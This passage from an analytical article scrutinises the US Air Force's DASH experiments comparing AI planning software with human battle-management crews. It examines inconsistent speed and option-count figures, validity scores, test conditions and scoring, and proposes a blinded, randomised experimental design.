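| DASH 1 | Problems answered, valid solutions, errors | Average decision time |
| DASH 2 | Time to recommend, number of options, errors | Measured, but no figures published |
| DASH 3 | Time to produce plans, share of plans that would work | No figures |

Cannon's summary of DASH 1 switches comparisons within a sentence, from the decision time of "the human-machine team" to the number of dilemmas the "machines" responded to. For DASH 2, the Department of War wrote that the final demonstrations compared human-only with human-machine performance, but the numbers in the same release are for machines. Henley's figures for DASH 3 compare human plans with "machine-generated recommendations".

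Software that generates plans quickly does not always make the crew faster. Suppose it produces ten plans in ten seconds and a battle manager needs 90 seconds to read each one. Reading them all takes 15 minutes, barely less than the 16 the crew needed without help. With the same software, a battle manager who reads only the top-ranked plan finishes in under two minutes, but the result then depends on how well the software ranked the plans.

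A finished plan can be better or worse than the software's draft. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an operator in DASH 3, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. She and her colleagues may have improved those drafts by supplying what was missing, but they could also have rejected good drafts or made them worse. Nobody outside the programme can tell, because the Air Force has published no score for plans that people finished with the software's help.

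### What people were up against in DASH 3

DASH 3 produced the widest published gap in quality between people and software, so the conditions people worked under matter most in that experiment. Ohlund described those conditions to Breaking Defense as caveats to the result. Each had a sensible reason, but most favoured the software.

The operators had an hour to solve problems that crossed several domains and fell outside their normal training. ABMS exists to connect forces across domains, so the test needed to go beyond familiar air tasks. But most of the operators had trained for air operations, and experience helps much less with unfamiliar problems. The problems were also new to the software, though perhaps less so to its developers. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told The War Zone that many of the DASH 2 companies had continued into DASH 3.

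An hour is a realistic limit, since a good plan that arrives too late is useless, but the limit favours whichever side works faster. A crew that runs out of time submits unfinished plans, and its score cannot distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of time. Giving some crews two hours would separate these causes.

Ohlund also wanted the operators under stress, with someone demanding a plan at once, because battle managers in a war will not be sitting and waiting for a problem to solve. This gives software a fair advantage, because it does not get flustered and would not in combat either. War would also put other strains on software, such as lost data links, jammed sensors and false reports planted by the enemy. None of these appears in the published accounts of DASH 3.

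The battle managers and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but Ohlund said that people sometimes forgot or misremembered it under pressure, whereas "the computer does not forget". In their normal work, battle managers would have known much of the material from years of training. The best-performing company had also reorganised the material before the test. A fairer baseline would give the unaided crew the same reorganised tables in a sortable spreadsheet. If the crew's plans then improved greatly, much of the software's advantage would have come from better-organised data.

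The organisers used unclassified approximations of weapons data because the real figures are classified and approving new software to handle them can take months. The companies could hardly have taken part otherwise. But this meant that operators in the "people alone" condition had to work without the real networks and performance data they normally rely on. Stand-in spreadsheets may also be cleaner than the data in a working headquarters, which would again favour the software.

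Some of the operators were junior, including an enlisted airman who, Ohlund said, had two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. He told SIGNAL Media that the group also had senior people, and that the organisers rotated Canadian and British operators through the same seats as the Americans. Real crews are mixed too, and a tool that helps only experts would be of limited use. But a junior airman in a real operations centre can ask a specialist in the room for help. The mix may have favoured the software, depending on how many operators were junior and whether they had anyone to ask, but the Air Force has disclosed neither.

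These conditions are a fairly good test of how an ordinary crew would cope with an unfamiliar problem in a hurry, but a poor test of whether software plans better than skilled people. A second baseline, with experienced crews working on familiar problems and real data, would help answer that question.

### Weather on white cards

The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added it by hand, a practice called white carding. Someone running the experiment tells the crew, for instance, that an airfield has closed or a flight will be late, and the crew has to deal with it. Exercises often use white carding for things a simulator cannot show.

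Officials differ on how much weather mattered. Finney told SIGNAL Media that including weather in DASH 3 was important, and called it a dilemma for the crew to discuss and work around. Ohlund told Henley that weather "wasn't a primary focus".

White cards can favour either the crew or the software. A person who hears that a runway is shut for two hours immediately understands what that means for a tanker based there. The software can account for the closure only if somebody enters it in a form the software can read. If nobody does, its plans will keep using the runway, and the scorers have to decide whether to count that as an error. If they don't, the crew will have been tested on a problem that the software was not. The published accounts do not explain how the tools received the cards.

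An organiser who sees a crew struggling may hold a card back without meaning to be unfair. Writing the cards in advance and delivering them to people and software at the same fixed times would prevent that. Even then, a card that closes an airfield does not test for plans that would fail under cloud, the kind of mistake Claude had described in DASH 2.

### What the Air Force has not published

SIGNAL Media quotes Finney as saying that a new capability "has got to be measured against something". The public knows little about how the Air Force did the measuring. For the 2025 experiments, it has not released:

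- the number of crews and the number of runs in each condition
- who scored the plans, and whether they knew which ones came from software
- the rules for scoring, such as whether one wrong fuel figure made a whole plan invalid
- the spread of results between crews, between problems and between tools
- the order of the runs, and which people took part in which.

The missing spread matters because very different sets of times can have the same average. Three crews that take 18, 19 and 20 minutes average 19, and so do three that take 8, 12 and 37. In the second case, one crew is much slower than the others, and a commander might do better to retrain that crew than to buy software for all three. The laboratory's 2024 hypothesis was partly about variation, so the laboratory presumably meant to measure the spread.

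For DASH 3, the Air Force published the share of workable plans for only the best tool, and compared it with a typical human result. Picking the best tool after the event tends to overstate its ability. If seven tools were equally good and luck moved each score by about ten percentage points (one standard deviation), the top score would average 13 or 14 points above the mean of the seven. To be fair, the Air Force could compare the best tool with the best crew, or test the winning tool again on new problems.

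Much of the missing information probably exists. The invitation to DASH 1 promised the results to government stakeholders. At one of the 2026 events, the laboratory's software took live measurements of both the baseline runs and the runs with companies' tools, but Henley's account contains no performance figures.

The Air Force Research Laboratory does not appear to have released a technical paper on the DASH series. The closest thing is an article in *Fight's On!* (2025), a newsletter from the laboratory's division that studies how people work with machines. In it, two scientists at the company Aptima describe SimMD, a method of evaluating simulators and other training technology. Operators, instructors and trainees rate the technology, and the ratings are checked for agreement. The scientists list AI for air battle management among SimMD's recent uses, but they don't mention DASH or report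 any results.

### A design that would settle more

A stronger experiment could keep most of the Las Vegas format. The developers would watch, build and test with operators as they do now, and then stop changing their code. People who had not seen the tools would then write two new scenarios, A and B, to test whether the software could handle problems it had not been adjusted for.

Suppose the Air Force can find 16 crews that did not help to build the tools. It spreads senior and junior people evenly among the crews, then randomly divides the crews into four groups of four. Because chance decides which crews get which order, an organiser cannot assign the keenest crews to the most promising software.

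| Group | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scenario A, unaided | Scenario B, with the tool |
| 2 | Scenario A, with the tool | Scenario B, unaided |
| 3 | Scenario B, unaided | Scenario A, with the tool |
| 4 | Scenario B, with the tool | Scenario A, unaided |

The software would also run both scenarios by itself, so a single event would produce all the comparisons. For the crews, the clock would start when a tasking arrived and stop when they submitted a plan they were willing to defend. Everyone would get the same clean data and white cards.

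The scorers should not know whether a person or the software wrote each plan. Officers who believe in the programme may score the software's plans too generously, and sceptics may score them too harshly. An assistant would shuffle the plans and copy each one into a standard form, because layout and phrasing easily reveal which ones the software wrote. Two experts would score each plan separately under rules fixed beforehand. If they often disagreed, the rules would need revising before anyone relied on the scores.

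The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the call to companies for DASH 3, expected software to generate more courses of action than people could analyse by hand. Experts can't read thousands of plans, but they can score a random sample of a few hundred, along with the option that each crew or tool ranked first.

Sixteen crews may be more than the Air Force can spare for two weeks. The number it needs depends on the size of the effect. If the time a tool saves varies from crew to crew with a standard deviation of five minutes, the average saving has a margin of error of about eight minutes with four crews and under three with 16. Four crews would therefore be enough to detect a saving of 15 minutes, but detecting smaller differences, especially in the quality of plans, would take 16. Hiding who or what wrote each plan would help with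 any number of crews and take little more than an assistant's time.

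## Measuring speed and the number of options

The Air Force has not released a table of timings from the 2025 experiments. The publicly available figures are about a dozen multiples, averages and round numbers, most of them from three officers. Some describe how long a crew took to decide, and others describe how long software took to produce a list of options.

| Event | Figure | Who gave it | What it describes |
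|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Time cut seven-fold | Cannon | Average decision time of the human-machine team |
| DASH 1 | More than twice as many problems | Cannon | Problems the software responded to, against people alone |
| DASH 1 | Three times as many valid solutions | Cannon | Output of the software |
| DASH 2 | Under 10 seconds | Air Force release | Time for software to produce recommendations |
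| DASH 2 | 8 seconds against 16 minutes | Claude | Time to generate options, software against people |
| DASH 2 | 16 times faster | Ohlund | Speed of the software's recommendations |
| DASH 2 | 10 options against 3 | Claude | Options generated, software against people |
| DASH 2 | 30 times as many options | Air Force release, Ohlund | Options generated, software against people |
| DASH 2 | More than 6,000 options from each of two companies | Air Force release, Ohlund | Output for about 20 problems in one hour |
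| DASH 3 | Under one minute | Ohlund | Time for software to generate courses of action |
| DASH 3 | "Up to 90% faster" | Ohlund | Software against "traditional methods" |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Air Force release | Time people typically took to generate courses of action |

### DASH 1: a crew's decision time

In Henley's account of DASH 1, Cannon said the human-machine team's average decision time fell seven-fold. This is the only speed figure from 2025 that describes people and software working together, so it comes closest to what a commander would want to know. But Cannon gave no times, so the fall could have been from 14 minutes to two or from 70 seconds to ten.

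Cannon's other two figures describe what the software did by itself. Breaking Defense reported that the tools had doubled the number of dilemmas people could address, but Cannon credited the software with responding to the extra dilemmas. A software response becomes a decision only when someone accepts it.

More of the software's gain came from reaching problems that people never got to than from finding extra answers to the same problem. If people answered ten problems and found one valid solution to each, for example, the software answered more than 20 and found 30 valid solutions, or fewer than 1.5 per problem. Reaching more problems may be the more valuable gain, since a second answer to one problem doesn't help with a problem nobody has looked at.

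Decisions came seven times faster, but the number of problems answered only a little more than doubled. This may be because the scenario ran out of problems. If it contained 24 and people answered ten, for example, a tool that answered all of them would have answered only 2.4 times as many. The Air Force has not said how many problems the scenario contained.

### Three speeds for DASH 2

*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley's official account of DASH 2, gives the software's time as less than ten seconds but includes no time for people. At a conference that September, Claude told The War Zone, "I think it was roughly eight seconds" for the algorithm to generate courses of action, against 16 minutes for the operators. He was recalling round numbers, and they covered only the time to generate options, not to choose one.

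By Claude's figures, the software took eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, or 960 seconds, so the software was 120 times faster. A reporter for Breaking Defense arrived at 400 by also counting the options. The software produced ten in eight seconds, or 1.25 per second, while people produced three in 16 minutes, or one every 320 seconds. At that rate, the software would produce 400 options in the time people needed for one. Counting the software's longer list as extra speed makes sense only if the extra options are worth having.

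The same article compared the 400 with the seven-fold gain in DASH 1 and called it radically faster. But the two numbers don't show progress from one event to the next, because one is a crew's decision time, the other is a program's rate of output, and the events tested different decisions.

Senior Airman Besner Carranza gave DefenseScoop a second human time for DASH 2, saying the entire process took his crew about ten minutes in the baseline run. That would be 75 times the eight-second figure. His crew may have been quicker than most or had an easier tasking. He said the process was much faster with the tools but didn't give a time for it.

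Ohlund's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the other reported times. He told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". If the software took eight seconds, people would have needed only 128 seconds, far less than Claude or Carranza reported. If people took 16 minutes, the software would have needed one minute.

Nothing the Air Force has published explains the gap between 16 and 120, but there are three possible explanations. A minute might be the time a crew took with the software, with eight seconds for the list and 52 for reading it and choosing, although Ohlund was talking about the machines. He may instead have averaged all seven tools. Six tools that took eight seconds and one that took just over six minutes would average one minute, but then "less than ten seconds" would not be true of every tool. Or somebody may have turned "16 minutes" into "sixteen-fold".

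### How many options the DASH 2 tools produced

The quantity figures also appear to conflict. Claude's figures of ten options for AI and three for people give a ratio of 3.3, while Ohlund and the official release put the increase at 30 times. The two most productive companies generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem, which is 100 times Claude's figure for people.

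These numbers are consistent if Claude was describing a typical tool and Ohlund an average. Suppose two of the seven teams produced 300 options per problem and the other five produced ten. The average is (2 × 300 + 5 × 10) ÷ 7, or about 93, which is 31 times the three options that people produced. The Air Force has not confirmed this calculation, and the match may be a coincidence. If it is right, "30 times more options" doesn't describe any single tool, because five produced about three times as many options as people and two produced 100 times as many.

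It is also unclear what the Air Force counted as one option. Ohlund said the tools ranked their recommendations according to the commander's intent and "the evolving situation". A tool that makes a new list whenever an aircraft moves could count the same pairing of bomber and missile dozens of times in an hour. Counting small variations separately can also inflate the total. The 56 workable plans for the drifting supply ship involve only five aircraft and two routes, which make ten combinations. The plans within each combination differ only in when the aircraft leaves and whether and when it refuels. A commander might reasonably count these plans as ten options, or as five if only the choice of aircraft matters.

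### Under a minute in DASH 3

For DASH 3, Henley quoted Ohlund as saying that the software generated courses of action in under one minute and was up to 90% faster than traditional methods. She gave about 19 minutes as the typical time for people. These figures appear inconsistent, because cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves 1.9 minutes. Getting below one minute takes a cut of about 95% or more, but "up to 90%" should already describe the best case.

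Ohlund may have had a different baseline in mind. One minute is 90% less than ten minutes, and Henley wrote in the same article that planning by hand once took "minutes or tens of minutes". If both the 19 minutes and the one minute are right, "up to 90%" understates the gain, because a 90% cut in time is a ten-fold speedup and these times give at least a 19-fold one.

Henley did not say whether people produced one plan or several in their 19 minutes, or how many the software produced in its one minute. Breaking Defense reported that at least one tool generated more plans than people did, and in less time, but gave no number. So DASH 3 has no count to compare with the 6,000 options in DASH 2.

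### From a list of options to a decision

Five seconds is far too short to check a fuel plan, but even at that pace per option, a battle manager would need 8 hours and 20 minutes to look through the 6,000 options in an hour's output from one tool. The 300 options for a single problem would take 25 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people needed, by Claude's figures, to come up with options of their own.

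Even a crew that accepted the first option on every list would speed up the whole process by less than the headline figures, because generating options is only part of the job. Suppose 40 minutes pass between the arrival of a tasking and the order to an aircraft. Planning takes 16 of them, and other people spend the remaining 24 confirming the report, getting permission and passing on the order. If software removed the planning time, the process would still take 24 minutes, making it only 1.67 times faster (40 ÷ 24).

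Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the example, *p* is 16/40, or 0.4. The whole process takes 25 minutes with Ohlund's sixteen-fold gain and 24 minutes and 8 seconds with Claude's 120-fold gain, so the unexplained gap between the two officers' figures changes the total by 52 seconds. If the crew spends five minutes checking the software's plan, the difference matters even less, and the process is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

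Generating courses of action is just one of the 13 battle management decisions. If they all took equally long, which is unlikely, eliminating the time spent on one would make the whole process about 1.08 times as fast (13 ÷ 12). Larger gains would have to come from tools for the other 12 decisions or from people outside the crew working faster.

Amdahl's law limits the speedup less when taskings pile up, as Carranza said they do. Suppose four arrive together and one battle manager plans them in turn. Without software, the fourth waits 48 minutes before anyone starts on it and is finished after 88. If planning takes one minute each with software, the fourth waits three minutes and is finished after 28, about three times sooner. This assumes that the people who give permission and pass on orders can handle all four at once; otherwise, taskings will wait for them instead.

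The Air Force can learn about such queues by counting finished taskings, but not by timing the software alone. A battle manager gave a rough count after MASH in 2026.

### The case for many options

Ohlund's main argument after DASH 2 was that so much output lets commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", as the Department of War quoted him. Attacking several targets at once requires plans that don't compete for the same tanker or jammer. If the best plans for five targets all need one tanker, the crew needs alternatives for four of them. The lists can still be short, because three options for each of 20 problems already give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. It matters more that the three options use different aircraft and tankers. A program would have to search the combinations, so in this case long lists are useful mainly to other software.

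After DASH 3, he argued for keeping several options available, so that if one of a bomber's routes to its target closes, the crew can switch to another that the software has already worked out.

The software's speed weakens this argument somewhat. A crew that can get a new list in eight seconds has little use for an old one based on a situation that no longer exists. Alternatives are worth keeping when they need preparation, such as a tanker already in the air or a request to the commander who controls a satellite. But a tanker that waits for one mission is unavailable for another, so a commander can keep two or three such alternatives open but not 300.

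The argument that convinced some operators was that software suggests options a crew would not have considered. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger gave the example of using a satellite instead of a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. Zall told DefenseScoop that the aim is to give people a rich set of options that are "counterbalancing human biases". This is a good reason for a varied list, particularly for crews who know little about the other services' equipment. However, one unfamiliar option is enough to make the difference, and it has to be high enough on the list for the crew to see it.

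### Why the order of the list matters

The number of options a tool generates matters much less than how well it sorts them. If a crew has time to read only five options out of 300 and the list is in random order, the chance that the best one is among those five is under 2%. If the software always puts the best option in the top five, the crew will see it however long the list is.

Longer lists also bring diminishing returns. Suppose plans vary in quality from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. On average, the best of three plans scores 75, the best of ten scores 91 and the best of 300 scores 99.7. The first seven extra plans add 16 points, while the next 290 add fewer than nine. These gains also assume that the software ranks the plans correctly. If a data error makes 1% of the plans look far better than they are, a list of ten will probably contain none of them, but a list of 300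 will contain about three, ranked at the top.

Research on ground combat has produced one way to shorten the list. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that selects positions for a battalion's platoons from 14 locations. With ten different platoons there are 14¹⁰, or about 289 billion, possible placements. The program simulates about 4,500 of them against an advancing enemy, starting with 256 that cover the range of possibilities. It creates the rest by moving a platoon or mixing two existing placements, favoring those that did well, and drops the worst each time it adds one.

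The software groups placements that have similar positions and outcomes and presents each group as one kind of plan, so the decision-maker does not have to read 4,500 plans. The simulation ignores terrain and weather, and the enemy follows fixed routes, so it is weak evidence that the plans would work. Grouping would still suit the Las Vegas tools, because it keeps near-copies from filling the top of the list. A count of options can also be arbitrary, since the developers could truthfully report 289 billion, 4,500, 256 or the number of groups.

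In the design by Park and colleagues, choosing a plan is a separate phase after generating the options. The software compares plans by their probability of success, expected losses and reliability. It also has to show commanders how it reached each estimate and at which stage of the operation a plan gains or loses its advantage. Timing only how long the software takes to produce the list would leave out the time commanders spend reading this information.

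Ohlund seems to agree that sorting matters. He told SIGNAL Media that in a more automated arrangement the computer would do the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing" and leave a person to make some final decisions. After MASH, he spoke of giving commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions", according to DefenseScoop. The DASH 2 tools ranked their options, and Carranza's crew chose from those lists.

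The Air Force has not published any measure of how good those rankings were. It could have experts choose the best plan for each of the 20 or so problems in DASH 2, then count how often each tool ranked that plan, or an equally good one, in its top three. With seven tools, there would be about 140 lists to check, so the experts would have to read about 420 plans instead of many thousands.

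## Measuring whether the options would work

A good ranking is useful only if the options at the top would work. The Air Force has published one direct comparison of how often software and people produce valid options. In DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's options were valid, compared with 48% of people's. After the two earlier experiments, officials said only that the software's errors were similar to people's.

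### Valid, best and successful

Henley reported the DASH 3 scores as "viability and tactical validity" but defined neither term. The closest thing to a definition is Cannon's description, after the 2024 sprint, of a good option as "physically possible and tactically sound". Military schools use more exact criteria. *COA War Game*, a Marine Corps University training lesson, lists five tests that a course of action must pass before it can be adopted. The table applies them to the drifting supply ship, which the coastal radar could track from minute 120 to minute 210.

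| Test | Question | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Does it achieve the aim? | The jamming stops at minute 180, with the ship still in view |
| Feasible | Are there enough time and forces? | The jammer needs a tanker that is busy |
| Acceptable | Is the result worth the cost and risk? | Four aircrews fly within missile range to save an empty ship |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ from the other options? | It copies another plan but starts two minutes later |
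| Complete | Does it cover everything from start to finish? | It leaves the jammer without enough fuel to get home |

Several valid plans usually remain, and the commander supplies a second set of criteria for choosing the best one. The Marine Corps lesson lists speed, limits on casualties, political considerations and more than a dozen others. Two commanders can therefore agree that two plans are valid but disagree about which is better.

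Even a good plan can fail if, for instance, the radar crew changes frequency as soon as the jamming starts. NATO's planning doctrine, *AJP-5*, therefore has staffs wargame each course of action before they validate it and compare it with the others. They play a friendly action, the enemy's reaction and a counter-action, assess the result, and repeat the cycle from there. The published accounts of DASH 3 do not say whether assessors played the plans out like this or judged them on paper.

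A plan's chance of success can depend heavily on the enemy it faces, so a validity score of 97% does not mean a 97% chance of success. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written plans for an air attack in a simulation. In the easier of two scenarios, plans from the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time against an enemy controlled by another language model, 59% of the time against a simpler baseline enemy, and 48% of the time against one that predicted where the attacking aircraft would go.

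Huang and colleagues also compared how a language model, human experts and the simulation ranked seven plans. The experts' order matched the simulation's except that they swapped the top two. One plan read well but exposed its aircraft to heavy fire. The language model ranked it fourth, and the simulation ranked it sixth. The simulation's ranking is open to question, because elsewhere the paper lists success rates for seven identically numbered plans, and the plan ranked last succeeded most often. Either the plan numbers refer to different plans or the ranking measured something other than success.

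### Errors "on par" with people

| Event | Software | People | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Errors "on par with human error" | No figure | Cannon |
| DASH 2 | Error rates "commensurate with human error"; one company's options about 70% valid | No figure | Ohlund |
| DASH 3 | 97% valid for the best tool | 48% valid | Ohlund for the software, Henley for people |

Cannon's statement about DASH 1, which Henley quoted, could refer to the number of errors or to their share of all answers. The difference is large because he also said the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did. If people produced ten valid solutions and five invalid ones, the software would have produced 30 valid ones. At the same error rate, it would also have produced 15 invalid ones, so a crew would have three times as many bad options to weed out. With the same number of errors,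 it would have produced only five invalid ones, and one option in seven would have been bad instead of one in three. Ohlund spoke of "error rates" when he described DASH 2 to DefenseScoop, which suggests a share, but neither officer gave the human rate.

A claim that software performs as well as people also depends on which people it matched. On the Brazilian doctrine test, three of the four analysts scored ten out of ten and the fourth scored eight. Dantas and colleagues describe their laptop system, which also scored eight, as matching the human score, but it matched only the lowest-scoring analyst.

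Ohlund added that a single algorithm fix "would have" raised one company's share of valid options in DASH 2 from the actual result of about 70% to more than 90%. The Department of War used the same conditional wording in its release. No official has reported a run with the corrected tool, so the higher figure is a projection.

The projection is believable if one missing rule caused most of the bad options. Out of every 100 options, 30 were bad, and a fix that repaired 21 of them would raise the valid share to 91%. A filter that deleted bad options could reach the same share by catching 23 of the 30, because 70 of the remaining 77 would be valid. Unlike the filter, the repair would also give a commander 21 more usable plans. Either change might cause new errors on other problems, and checking for them would require another run.

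Claude's comments on DASH 2 were less positive than the official release. He told reporters that the software's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to The War Zone. The software may still have matched the people, since their options may have been no better.

### 97% against 48% in DASH 3

Ohlund described the 97% as "best in machine-class solutions", which could mean the best tool or the best of the tools' output. After interviewing him, Breaking Defense attributed the figure to one company's tool. The Air Force has not published scores for the other six tools, which may have scored nearly as high or no better than the people. Ohlund also said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

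The best tool got 3% of its options wrong and people got 52% wrong, about 17 times the rate. Part of that gap may come from people doing worse than in DASH 2. If the company that scored 70% in DASH 2 was typical, and software and people performed equally well then, people also scored about 70%. They would have fallen by 22 points in DASH 3, when they had an hour for unfamiliar problems, while the best software rose by 27. This is speculative, because nobody has said that the 70% was typical.

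The share of valid options also differs from the share of problems solved. Claude said people produced three options in DASH 2. If a crew did the same in DASH 3, and each option had an independent 48% chance of being valid, the chance of at least one valid option would be 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. The crew would usually give the commander a workable plan, although somebody would still have to recognise it. Software could reach 97% validity by submitting dozens of small variations on one safe plan. It would be more useful to a commander to know how often each side found at least one valid plan and how often its first choice was valid.

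### How much of the 97% could be luck

The 97% score may be partly luck, because it belongs to the best of seven tools. If all seven were equally good, with 85% of their options truly valid, and assessors scored 30 options from each, a tool would get 25.5 right on average. But it would have a 4.8% chance of getting at least 29 right, or about 97% or better. The chance that at least one of the seven would do so is 1 − 0.952⁷, or about 29%. Over many such contests, the winner would average a little over 93%, eight points above its true ability.

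A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty even without a contest. If assessors found 32 of 33 options valid, the score would be 97%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%. A tool with a true rate of 85% would score that high about 3% of the time. With 291 of 300 options valid, also 97%, the range would narrow to about 94% to 98%. These ranges assume that the options are independent tests. Ten options that rely on the same wrong fuel figure will fail together, so they provide little more evidence than one.

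The Air Force has not said how many options the assessors scored, but luck cannot explain the whole gap. If all seven tools had been only as good as the people, the best of them would have averaged about 60% on 30 options. If people had 16 valid options out of 33, the plausible range for them would be about 33% to 65%, well below the range for the tool. The best tool almost certainly outscored the people under the conditions of the test, but the size of its lead on new problems is much less certain.

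### An infrared weapon under cloud

Claude gave the clearest example of an invalid option after DASH 2: an infrared-guided weapon proposed for cloudy weather. Such a weapon homes in on heat, but cloud absorbs and scatters infrared radiation, so the weapon may never find its target. Claude was illustrating a type of mistake and may not have been describing a particular plan. Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle mistakes like this are harder for a reviewer to catch than an absurd plan.

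The software was at fault if it received a weather report and a note that the weapon needs a clear view, but produced the plan anyway. Claude's explanation, that developers ran out of time to include every factor, suggests that the fault was in the software.

If the weapons spreadsheet listed range and hit probability but nothing about cloud, the data were at fault, and a search program would have had no reason to reject the plan. A language model's training might have covered infrared and cloud. But developers commonly tell a model to rely only on the supplied data so that it doesn't invent facts, and that instruction also discourages it from using what it learned in training.

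The test itself may also have been at fault, because people had to add weather by hand. If nobody entered the cloud, assessors who marked the software's plan invalid were penalising it for missing information. A log of each tool's inputs would show whether the cloud was entered, but the Air Force has not released one.

The same gap could affect the DASH 3 scores. If nobody told the crews or the tools about cloud over a target, assessors had no reason to reject an infrared weapon there. They may have counted some options from both the crews and the tools as valid although those options would fail in bad weather.

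Adding a rule would help, but banning infrared weapons whenever it is cloudy would be too crude, because a weapon that drops below a high layer of cloud may still have time to find its target. The rule needs to account for the height of the cloud, the path of the weapon and the time its sensor takes to lock on, and somebody has to keep the cloud height up to date.

### Planning errors and hallucinations

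Claude's example of a DASH 2 error doesn't fit the usual meaning of "hallucination", the word The War Zone's headline used for the errors, because the software invented nothing. A plan that relied on a nonexistent tanker would be a hallucination. David Ware, a partner at McKinsey, made a similar distinction in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, saying that only generative AI hallucinates, whereas every kind of AI has problems with accuracy and bias. The two faults need different remedies, since checking names against a list of forces will catch the nonexistent tanker but not the problem with the cloud in Claude's example.

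Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. Henley defined the term in the same article as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs". The 3% of the best tool's options that were invalid would meet that definition, so Ohlund presumably meant invented facts. Henley wrote that organisers monitored the outputs throughout, but she did not say how many they checked or how.

The number of options checked matters because a check can miss hallucinations that occur at a low rate. As a rule of thumb, if checkers find none in *n* randomly chosen options, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, or 1% after 300 options. A tool that produced 6,000 options an hour, as two did in DASH 2, could then produce up to 60 hallucinations an hour without contradicting Ohlund's statement.

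Invented facts may be a small part of the problem, so a checker who looks only for them could miss most failures. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before planning courses of action. Of the required points on which the models failed, 60% were missing and under 2% contained incorrect or unsupported material. The models also made mistakes that the test's writers had anticipated, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, in about a quarter of the cases where those mistakes were possible.

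### Why the best tool did so well

Ohlund attributed the 97% to the winning company's work in putting the whole briefing package into a common form. This matters because planning software can combine numbers only if they mean the same thing. If one spreadsheet gives a missile's range as 40 nautical miles and another gives distances in kilometres, a program that ignores the units will treat the missile as a threat out to 40 kilometres when it can reach 74. Any route it plans between those distances will look safe but be within the missile's range. The same jammer may also appear under two names, so that the program assigns it to two places at once.

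Companies in DASH 2 struggled to combine their sources into a common data layer, and one team told DefenseScoop that each company handled this differently. The differences between tools may therefore have come as much from data preparation as from planning methods. The Air Force could separate the two by giving every tool the same cleaned data. If the tools then scored about the same, it would know to spend its money on data preparation.

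The DASH 3 package was short and the companies had it in advance, whereas Air Force generals describe problems with the data in their own headquarters. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey told a conference panel in September 2025 that incompatible data formats were among his toughest problems, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Maj. Gen. Michele Edmondson, who is responsible for the service's communications and cyber systems, said the Air Force struggles with data integrity, particularly close to the fighting.

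Small error rates in the data add up quickly. If a plan depends on ten facts and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of plans will contain at least one wrong fact (1 − 0.99¹⁰). At 3% per fact, the share rises to 26%. Some of those plans will still work, since a small error in fuel, for example, may not matter, but it would be hard to keep 97% of plans valid.

Language models can now do much of the tidying by converting units, matching names and turning written orders into tables, so repeating the winning company's preparation need not take a team days. But a correctly formatted report that a missile battery has moved may still be an hour out of date, or the enemy may have planted it. Dealing with that requires a second source and a record of when each fact arrived, neither of which appears in the published accounts of DASH 3.

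### Other comparisons of AI and human planning

Other recent tests found a much smaller gap between AI and people than DASH 3 did, or none. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) has the design closest to a fair contest. Six officers and three language models analysed ten historical battles after the researchers removed names, dates and places. Coders compared each answer with about 30 facts about the battle, without knowing who had written it. The best officer, a captain, scored 0.893 on a measure that combines accuracy with completeness, and the best model scored 0.874.

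The officers were better at judging terrain, and the models were better at tracing how one event would lead to others. Doumanas and colleagues ran no statistical test on the difference, which is small enough to be due to chance. Their measure also gives higher scores for agreement with what happened in the battle, so a plan that improved on the historical one would get no extra points for it.

At the US Army Command and General Staff College, 14 students did a mission analysis largely by hand while two students used AI agents. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Weist and Kepley (2026) rated the AI brief as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and graphics. Their scale treated the human brief as perfect, so the AI brief got no credit where it was better, as with its mission statement, which they judged clearer. They attributed the AI brief's lack of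 a risk assessment to the instructions the agents had received.

*Can AI Pass the US Army War College* reports that AI earned an A-minus in all three categories of a mock oral examination in February 2026. The questions were about strategy and military culture, however, so the answers did not have to meet practical constraints such as getting a tanker to the right place on time.

Scoring is a weak point in all such studies. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four trained planners to mark the same 190 items as pass or fail, using written criteria. Their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they split evenly on 26 items. If the DASH 3 assessors agreed no better, another panel might have given noticeably different scores. The Air Force could check by having a second panel mark a sample of the plans.

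### What current models could do

The DASH 3 tools date from September 2025, and their developers had two weeks to develop them. The two comparisons with human planners outside the Air Force also used old models. The study of battles used early-2025 systems, and the staff college used the equivalent of GPT-4.1. None of these results shows the limit of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues more recently tested 20 models on ten fictional crises. The best, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the experts' criteria. The models made 58% of the required points when a single document stated the answer, but only 33% when they had to infer it. The researchers compared a stronger and a weaker model from each of four families, and the stronger one did better in three. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Astra gained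 another 0.078 when the researchers removed the 3,000-word limit.

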